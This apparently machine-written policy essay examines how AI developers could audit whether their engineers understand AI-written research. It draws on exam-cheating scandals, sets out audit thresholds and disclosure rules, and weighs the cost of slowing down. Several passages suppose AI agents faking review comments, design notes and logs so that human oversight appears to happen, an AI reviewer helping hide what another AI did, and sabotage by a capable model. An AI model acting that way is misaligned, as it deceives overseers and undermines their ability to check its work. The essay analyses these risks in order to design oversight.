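Ernst & Young agreed in 2022 to pay $100 million, the SEC's largest penalty against an audit firm. Almost 50 of its auditors had shared answers to an ethics exam, and hundreds more had cheated on other courses, according to Bloomberg's *EY Pays $100 Million SEC Fine Over CPA Ethics Exam Cheaters*. The firm also misled investigators by telling them it had no current problem with cheating, although it had already heard of a possible case, according to the SEC's *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty* (2022).

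The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million in 2024. According to Ho, in *US audit regulator imposes record penalty on KPMG Netherlands*, more than 500 of the firm's professionals had cheated over about five years. They included the head of assurance, who sat on the management board. The firm claimed that it knew nothing about the cheating before a whistleblower's report in July 2022, but the PCAOB (2024) found that members of both its boards had taken part. By the time of the fine, the PCAOB had sanctioned nine firms since 2021 over shared answers.

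Regulators can penalise only the firms they catch, so these cases can't show how common cheating is, but they do show that a high pass rate means little when an organisation runs its own exam. A comprehension quiz that engineers take at their desks, on the developer's own server, would have the same weaknesses as KPMG's exams. Staff could share answers, someone could change the pass mark, and managers would usually be the first to hear about any cheating.

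### Inflated scores in schools

Investigators can sometimes detect cheating from the answers alone. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched test results from Chicago's public elementary schools for classrooms where scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and where many pupils had given identical strings of answers. A teacher who fills in the same answers on several pupils' sheets can produce such strings. Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year, and that even modest changes in incentives strongly affected how often they did it.

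In 2002, Chicago allowed a retest of more than 100 classrooms to check the method. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms the method had flagged. Classrooms chosen at random kept their gains, as did those with large gains but no suspicious answers.

A developer could run a similar check if several hundred engineers took the same multiple-choice quiz. The developer should also give the quiz to its own AI models, since engineers who secretly consult a model will tend to repeat its mistakes. Matching mistakes wouldn't prove cheating, because an engineer may have learned the wrong answer from the model months earlier. The method requires many people to answer the same questions, so it wouldn't work for ten engineers who each explain different code.

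Scores can also become inflated without cheating. In the 1990s, Kentucky introduced a state test and rewarded or penalised schools based on the results. The education researchers Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared its results with those of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that carried no consequences for schools, so teachers had little reason to prepare pupils for it. Over two years, fourth-graders' reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test but didn't rise at all on the federal test. Mathematics scores rose on both tests, but about four times as much on the state test.

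The two tests didn't cover exactly the same material, so some of the difference could reflect real learning that only the state test measured. But pupils whose reading had improved that much should have done at least a little better on another reading test.

A developer could repeat Kentucky's mistake with good intentions. If its quiz always covers the stop button, the data filters and the scoring code, its training course will come to concentrate on those topics, and scores will rise. Engineers may be no better at explaining the rest of the system, and might be worse if the course used to cover it.

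### What AI makes easier

The missile officers needed colleagues who had already seen the exam, but a person with an AI model can cheat without that help. In November 2026, the top scorer in South Korea's tax accountant exam admitted to cheating with a miniature camera, a smartphone and generative AI. *Top tax accountant exam scorer admits to cheating using AI* (Jung, 2026) reports that the candidate had answered 159 of 160 questions correctly in the first stage. The candidate used the same methods in the accountancy exam but failed. *Aspiring accountants face tougher odds as AI reshapes hiring* (Park, 2026) quotes another candidate, who missed the accountancy pass mark by less than a point, as saying that nobody might ever have known without the confession.

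AI agents working at an AI developer can easily fake most proxy indicators. An agent could add a plausible comment to each of 40,000 code changes, write design notes for all of them, and make the logs look as if an engineer had questioned its work. This could happen without anyone ordering it, because an engineer might ask an agent to "help with review" to save time and not notice how this affected the statistics.

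AI coaching is harder to judge. The metric should encourage engineers to have a model explain a change before they approve it. Coaching that comes only after auditors announce a meeting still improves an engineer's understanding of the system, but it makes the result overstate what the engineer understood when they approved the change. Comprehension audits give short notice and include follow-up questions for this reason.

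Teams can also divide work into pieces that are easy to explain. Suppose the team that built the experiment harness had presented it as three contributions: code that scores runs, code that ranks them, and a queue that passes on the best model. Somebody could have explained each piece correctly, but nobody would have had to explain the danger, which came from an unfinished run passing through all three. Bodkin and colleagues define a contribution by its purpose and effect, so auditors could treat the three pieces as one, but only if they knew the system well enough to see that the pieces belong together.

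A less obvious way to game a comprehension audit is to move a decision out of the code and into a model. These audits require a team to explain its code, but not the inner causes of a model's behaviour. Suppose a program uses 12 conditions to decide when to abandon an experiment, and nobody can explain four of them. The team could replace all 12 with one line that asks a model to decide. Anyone could explain that line, but the decisions would be no easier to understand. Auditors should therefore ask how the team tested the model's decisions and when they tend to be wrong.

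Some responses to a metric are welcome. If auditors examine training code more often than dashboards, engineers will study the training code more. This is good if mistakes there do more harm, but bad if auditors chose training code only because it is easy to sample, and so neglect decisions that people make in meetings. A team might also give up a clever design for a simpler one that it can explain. The metric would have changed the research, as Campbell's law predicts, but probably for the better, since a simple system is easier to fix in an emergency. The developer may lose some performance, though, and a competitor without such a metric could keep the clever design.

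### Defences and their costs

An unannounced test leaves little time to cram or arrange help. It also interrupts work, and it stops being a surprise once someone who has taken it messages the others. A developer whose engineers work overnight would have to test a whole shift at once or give each person different questions. It would also need to follow up on absences, because people who expect to fail have a reason to avoid the test.

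Changing the questions makes leaked answers less useful. Suppose an engineer knows 60% of the material and has memorised the answers to last month's 20 questions. If the developer reuses them, the engineer scores 100%. If it draws 20 questions at random from a bank of 300, usually only one or two of the memorised questions will appear, and the engineer will score about 63% on average. But somebody has to write the 300 questions and replace them as the system changes. New questions may also be harder, so a falling average might not mean that people understand less. Repeating a few old questions would help show whether understanding has fallen or the questions have become harder, but the repeated questions are the most likely to leak.

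A test-taker who secretly uses an AI model can answer even questions nobody has seen before. An examiner in the room can watch for devices and ask for an immediate explanation, but can question only a few people a day.

Several measures are harder to fake than one if the developer reports them separately. If it averages them, staff will work on whichever is easiest to raise. For example, if comments, quiz scores and faults found count equally, a team that missed faults could raise its average by having an agent write more comments. Each extra measure also takes time and adds a chance of a false alarm. With five independent measures that each wrongly signal a problem 5% of the time, at least one will do so 23% of the time.

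A hidden second measure can be used to estimate how inflated the main one has become, as the federal test was in Kentucky. Suppose the average score on a developer's regular quiz rises from 70 to 82 in a year. An outside examiner also gives some engineers a different quiz on the same system and keeps its questions and results secret from managers. The average on that quiz rises only from 70 to 73, so the regular quiz seems to overstate the improvement by nine of the 12 points.

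This estimate requires many participants. If a separate group of 100 engineers took each quiz each year, and scores had a standard deviation of 15, the nine points would have a margin of error of about six points. With groups of 25, the margin would be about 12, so there might be no inflation. Secrecy also prevents engineers from learning from their results. And if managers discover that the hidden quiz can delay a release, they will try to find out what is in it.

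People have less reason to cheat when less depends on their own scores. Bodkin and colleagues want failed audits to have no effect on performance reviews, and the Air Force stopped rewarding perfect scores. With lower stakes, though, people may not try as hard, so a low score might reflect boredom. Their managers may also still have a lot to lose. Jacob and Levitt found cheating by teachers and administrators, who weren't taking the test themselves. A manager whose release depends on a quiz shouldn't run it, mark it or choose who takes it.

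Using independent graders also removes a developer's temptation to mark answers leniently. FDA reviewers, for example, marked some answers about the Opill leaflet more strictly than the drug's maker had. But few graders know enough about AI research, and independence doesn't guarantee honesty, as the audit firms showed despite being independent of the companies they checked. Rotating auditors, as Bodkin and colleagues propose, makes cosy relationships less likely, but every new auditor needs time to learn the system.

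### Must nothing depend on the metric?

The evidence doesn't support a reading of Goodhart's law so strong that a metric is reliable only if nothing depends on it. People sometimes cheat even when little is at stake, as many participants did in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot. Chicago's test scores had real consequences but still contained useful information, as the randomly chosen classrooms kept their gains when retested. This result is only partly reassuring, because a retest of the same kind can't detect the inflation that Koretz and Barron found.

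In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome of optimizing a measure depends heavily on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. When such gaps are common enough, chasing ever higher scores can become useless (the "weak" form of Goodhart's law) or harmful (the "strong" form).

A few people cheating could make quiz scores useless for choosing a lead overseer, while the scores remain a fair guide to whether the staff as a whole are falling behind. Suppose 100 engineers take a quiz and luck moves each score by only a few points. Without cheating, the top scorer is probably one of the best engineers. But if two of them know only 60% of the material and use a hidden device to score 100%, they will probably come top, as the South Korean candidate did, and a developer that promoted its highest scorers would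 promote them. Their cheating would raise the average for all 100 by only 0.8 points.

The average score is reliable only while cheating is rare. It would have been badly inflated at Malmstrom, where investigators implicated nearly half the launch officers. How far cheating spreads depends on what people gain by it, how hard it is and how likely they are to get caught. Review comments are especially vulnerable because an agent can produce thousands of them and nobody can easily tell. A developer should therefore never make a release depend on them. It could give more weight to an oral examination with an outside examiner and occasional retests, since the examination is hard to fake and a retest may expose cheating.

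## Setting thresholds and deciding what follows

Even when comprehension is measured honestly, the developer still has to decide how to respond to the result. If teams fail three of 22 comprehension audits in a quarter, someone has to decide whether that is bad enough to stop work, and which work to stop. It is better to decide this before the results come in, because everyone has a reason to be lenient once a release is late.

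### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that oversight of AI is real only above a certain level of understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. The threshold varies with the task and the person's role. Above it, a person can find faults in output that looks right, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop or ask for help. Strength in one of these abilities can't make up for lacking another, so an average score would be misleading. The lead of the experiment harness, for example, would have to notice that a crashed run had ranked too high, work out how the harness had scored it, and know to stop sending models to other teams in the meantime.

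Lin and colleagues argue that when an AI supplies finished work, people no longer build the reasoning themselves, and they may stop checking early if the answer is fluent. Their understanding fades, but nobody notices because the AI makes up for it, until something unusual happens and they have to work out which assumption failed. The paper concludes that oversight often collapses at a threshold instead of weakening steadily. It adds that a more accurate AI could make the loss harder to notice, because people get less practice at dealing with failures.

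They cite research on automation and skill, but they ran no experiment, and their curve is only an illustration. A sudden failure doesn't prove that a threshold exists. If understanding declined steadily and a serious anomaly came once a year, the company would still discover the loss all at once. Researchers could look for a threshold by giving a seeded-fault trial to people who know different amounts about a system. If detection drops sharply below some level of knowledge, that level is a natural place to set the limit, but if it falls gradually, the limit is a choice about how much risk to accept.

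Lin and colleagues also leave most practical questions open. For each role, they want institutions to specify what people must still understand, how to test it without AI, and what counts as failure. Their tests for software engineers include diagnosing planted bugs. But they give no pass mark or testing schedule, and they state that the threshold "is not a regulatory proposal". When people fall below it, an institution should redesign how they work with the AI, change their role, or give the responsibility to someone who can exercise it. A developer would still have to decide when to halt a project.

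### What existing thresholds measure

Developers' safety policies already contain thresholds. Bodkin and colleagues found that these depend on technical evidence, such as whether a model has dangerous capabilities or behaves in ways its developer didn't intend. Some newer proposals would limit the computing power used for capabilities research, or make developers wait before using a new model in their own research. None of these depends on evidence that the people responsible understand the work.

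Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, first released in September 2023 and now in version 3.4, as a voluntary framework. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that its threshold for automated research can be met in two ways. The first is if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost. The second is if the company observes or expects two years of normal progress in one year, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase and further acceleration likely.

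On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. A company that counts expected progress can act earlier, because benchmark scores only show that research sped up after the research has happened. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

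The announcement didn't specify any halt, and Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy calls for recording critical development activity at this point and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also revealed a delay in training.

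Anthropic also warned in the filing that parts of its work could become "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control". A threshold based on speed addresses this only indirectly, because progress could double through a few simple ideas that everyone understands, or stay flat while agents fill the codebase with work that nobody can explain. A comprehension threshold would catch the second case, and it could also take expected changes into account. A developer that plans to triple its agents' output next quarter without hiring more engineers has reason to act before any team fails an audit.

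### Three failures in 22 audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose that one failed audit should stop work on the audited contribution and that repeated failures should bring wider restrictions. They leave each developer to specify in its safety policy how many failures lead to which restrictions.

Suppose a developer holds 22 randomly chosen audits every quarter and promises company-wide action if three or more fail. If a fraction *f* of all its contributions would fail an audit, and failures are independent, the chance of triggering action is

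P(action) = 1 − Σ C(22, i) fⁱ (1 − f)²²⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to 2

A different cut-off changes where the sum ends. The chances in a single quarter are:

| Failures needed for action | True failure rate 5% | True failure rate 10% | True failure rate 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 30% | 66% | 99% |
| 3 or more | 9% | 38% | 94% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 17% | 84% |
| 5 or more | 0.4% | 6% | 68% |

With a cut-off of three failures, there is a 94% chance of catching the developer whose staff can't explain 25% of their work. The developer with a 5% failure rate is usually left alone in any one quarter, but it has a 33% chance of triggering action at least once over four quarters. Weak auditing makes it more likely that the worse developer is missed. If auditors recognise only 70% of failures, the chance of catching it falls to 77%.

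The best cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A needless halt delays products and leaves people idle, and it may make staff stop taking the audits seriously. If the audits miss a real problem, the company spends another quarter building on work that nobody can explain, and may train a flaw into its next model.

Suppose one developer in five has a failure rate of 25% and the others have a rate of 5%. Acting at three failures is then better than acting at four if a missed problem does more than about three times as much harm as a needless halt. Acting at two is better still only if it does more than about 18 times as much. If one developer in 20 has the higher rate, acting at three is better than acting at four only if a missed problem does more than about 14 times as much harm. Nobody knows these numbers yet. But the company bears the harm of a needless halt immediately,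 while other people may bear much of the harm from a missed problem, so a company that sets its own cut-off will probably set it too high.

A second round of audits can help. For example, three failures could lead to 22 more random audits, with a company-wide halt only if at least three of those also fail. The developer with a 5% failure rate would then have a less than 1% chance of a halt in any quarter, and the developer with a 25% rate would have an 88% chance. Both results are better than those from acting at four failures in a single round. However, the second round would delay the decision by 11 weeks if two auditors worked at the pace of the proposed pilot.

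This arithmetic can't determine what failure rate is acceptable. A rate of 5% might be fine if the failures are all in minor dashboards, but alarming if one is in the code that monitors the agents. A single failure in code like that should trigger action. For other code, a pilot could check whether contributions that fail audits later have more serious defects than those that pass. If they don't, there is little reason to stop a company over those failures.

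### What a bad result should stop

Weak evidence can justify cheap responses, such as publishing a figure or looking more closely. Stopping work requires a direct test. One possible scale, partly based on the remedies that Bodkin and colleagues propose, would be:

| Result | What the developer does | When it can stop doing so |
|---|---|---|
| A proxy indicator worsens | Discloses it and asks auditors to look at the teams involved | The auditors have explained the change |
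| One contribution fails an audit | Halts that contribution and every release that depends on it | The auditors confirm that the team can now explain it |
| At least three of 22 random audits fail | Holds agents' output and permissions at current levels, and arranges a second round | Fewer than three audits in the second round fail |
| At least three audits in the second round fail | Halts major releases and stops introducing new models into its research | The developer has fixed the cause, and a later round goes well |

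A pause in public releases, like the one Anthropic announced, doesn't necessarily reduce how much work agents do inside the company, so staff could fall further behind in understanding that work during the pause. A halt for poor comprehension should also cover internal releases and limit how much new work the agents submit. It shouldn't shut everything down, because engineers may need to run a system to learn how it works, and urgent security fixes can't wait.

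Bodkin and colleagues would also have the company withdraw releases after repeated failures, or after failures that affect critical systems. Going back to an older version could reopen a security hole that the newer one fixed, so someone would need to compare the two first.

### Who should see the figures

Bodkin and colleagues would give each audit report to the team, its managers, the company's leaders and whoever oversees its safety, which could include a regulator. The company could also publish a redacted version. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers share some sensitive metrics only with auditors or key officials.

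Chan and colleagues propose industry-wide totals for some metrics. These protect trade secrets, but they don't show a regulator which company to stop. The regulator needs each developer's results, with enough detail to challenge a favourable grade. The public could see less, such as the number of random audits, the number of failures and whether the developer crossed a threshold. The developer should publish the margin of error with these counts so that readers don't mistake random variation for improvement.

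A threshold also needs a rule for where and when the developer will announce crossing it. Two days after Anthropic's filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors reading the prospectus could have learned about it before some people who follow AI safety did.

### Whether a fixed limit tracks the danger

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. The researchers were split on whether "red lines" for automated research, limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments, were a good idea, though almost all favoured more transparency.

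One of the 25, a forecaster, said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. A limit on a benchmark score is easy to check, but a model could exceed it without being dangerous. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the real worry, but nobody can say exactly when it begins. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or feared that a limit would come too early and block useful work, or too late to help. The 25 aren't a representative sample, since 182 people were invited and only these accepted, and they spoke a year before the acceleration that Anthropic has reported.

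Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits as a more specific threshold. An audit also avoids part of the timing problem, because it tests what people understand now, so no one has to predict which capability will be dangerous. If AI does more of the research and people still understand it, the threshold doesn't restrict that research.

But the forecaster's objection still applies, because a concrete result like "three failures in 22" is only loosely connected to catastrophe. A team could explain every part of a dangerous system, pass its audit and release the system anyway. A comprehension threshold therefore can't replace tests of what models can do. Verification is also still difficult because it depends on auditors having deep access to the company. Mandatory reporting, which one interviewee preferred to hard red lines, would be a sensible way to begin. A year of published results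 would show how much failure rates vary before anyone had to set a limit.

### The cost of slowing down

A developer that stops to understand its work may fall behind one that doesn't. A professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected people to become the bottleneck in research and predicted that "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means."

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October prospectus as evidence of this pressure. In his account, Anthropic plans to have AI improve AI, claims that it will lose to rivals otherwise, and won't slow down alone. The November pause shows that it was willing to accept some of the disadvantage alone. But according to Zinner, its policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, and Anthropic says of these, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

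Lin and colleagues reply that brief checks at the right moments can preserve understanding without much delay. This is fair for testing, since the proposed pilot would take only about 150 hours of staff time. But it doesn't address the worry about halts, which account for most of the burden.

A common rule would help more, because rivals would have to stop for the same reasons. Bodkin and colleagues consider outside mandates on competing developers the strongest protection against pressure to weaken the audits. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then proposed five principles for legislation, including embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent fully self-improving AI. Staff understanding isn't one of the five, though evaluators inside the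 company could test it.

National laws don't bind foreign rivals. Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first, and he wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety. Until the two countries do so, a country with strict thresholds risks falling behind if its lead is small. A rule that halts one contribution for a week carries much less of this risk than one that halts a whole company, which is another reason to begin with narrow consequences.

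### Whether people need to understand the work at all

Some would say the whole effort is misguided. Programmers manage without reading what a compiler produces, so people might not need to understand AI-written research if AI reviewers, tests and proofs become reliable enough. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI could come to make fewer errors than people, and that automated tools could oversee research better or more cheaply. They note that compilers have rare bugs that cause subtle problems, but nobody concludes that programmers should go back to reading machine code.

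Machine-checked proof is an especially good example, because a small, well-tested program checks every step and people can rely on the result without following the argument. If the harness team had asked an AI to prove that no unfinished run could enter the ranking, the attempt would have failed because the claim was false, and the team would have found the fault without reading the code.

However, someone has to think to ask for that proof and know that it covers what matters. A team that asked only for proof that the harness always picks the highest score would have got it, and the fault would have remained. Much AI research also involves claims that nobody can yet state precisely enough to prove, such as the claim that a benchmark measures honesty.

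*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a middle position. People needn't review every action or understand every computation, because automated checks and limits on what an AI may do can keep its work within bounds that people can assess. But whoever approves the important decisions needs usable evidence, time to study it and the authority to change the outcome. On this view, the engineers could leave most of the harness's code unread as long as they knew what its tests did and didn't cover.

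Bodkin and colleagues would require more, arguing that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone makes a strong, evidence-backed case that this is safe. They point out that even groups trying to fully automate AI research admit that making it safe is an unsolved problem. It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on those who want to replace human understanding when mistakes could be catastrophic, but that doesn't show that people are better reviewers. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers fixed only 39% of the silent faults.

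The warning from Lin and colleagues that reliable AI leaves people unprepared is also incomplete, because having fewer failures can outweigh people's reduced ability to recover from them. Suppose better AI cuts serious failures from 100 a year to two, while the share that people can recover from falls from 90% to 20%. Unrecovered failures still drop from ten a year to 1.6. Human understanding would then be worth preserving only if the remaining failures were much worse than the old ones. They might be, if an AI reviewer misses the same problems as the AI it checks or helps hide what that AI did.

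A developer could test part of this by planting the same faults for AI reviewers, for people, and for both together. If the AI reviewers found 95% of the faults in some kind of code and adding people caught almost no more, an outside auditor could lower the comprehension requirement for that code. The team would still have to explain how it tested the AI reviewers and which faults they missed. The test wouldn't show how well reviewers catch faults that nobody knows how to plant, such as sabotage by a capable model.

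A researcher at an AI company told Field and colleagues that an AI might one day do things it couldn't explain to people, just as a ten-year-old couldn't grasp how today's language models work. If that happened, every team would fail its audit, and more training wouldn't help. A comprehension threshold would then in effect ban that kind of research, unless regulators accepted other evidence that it was safe.
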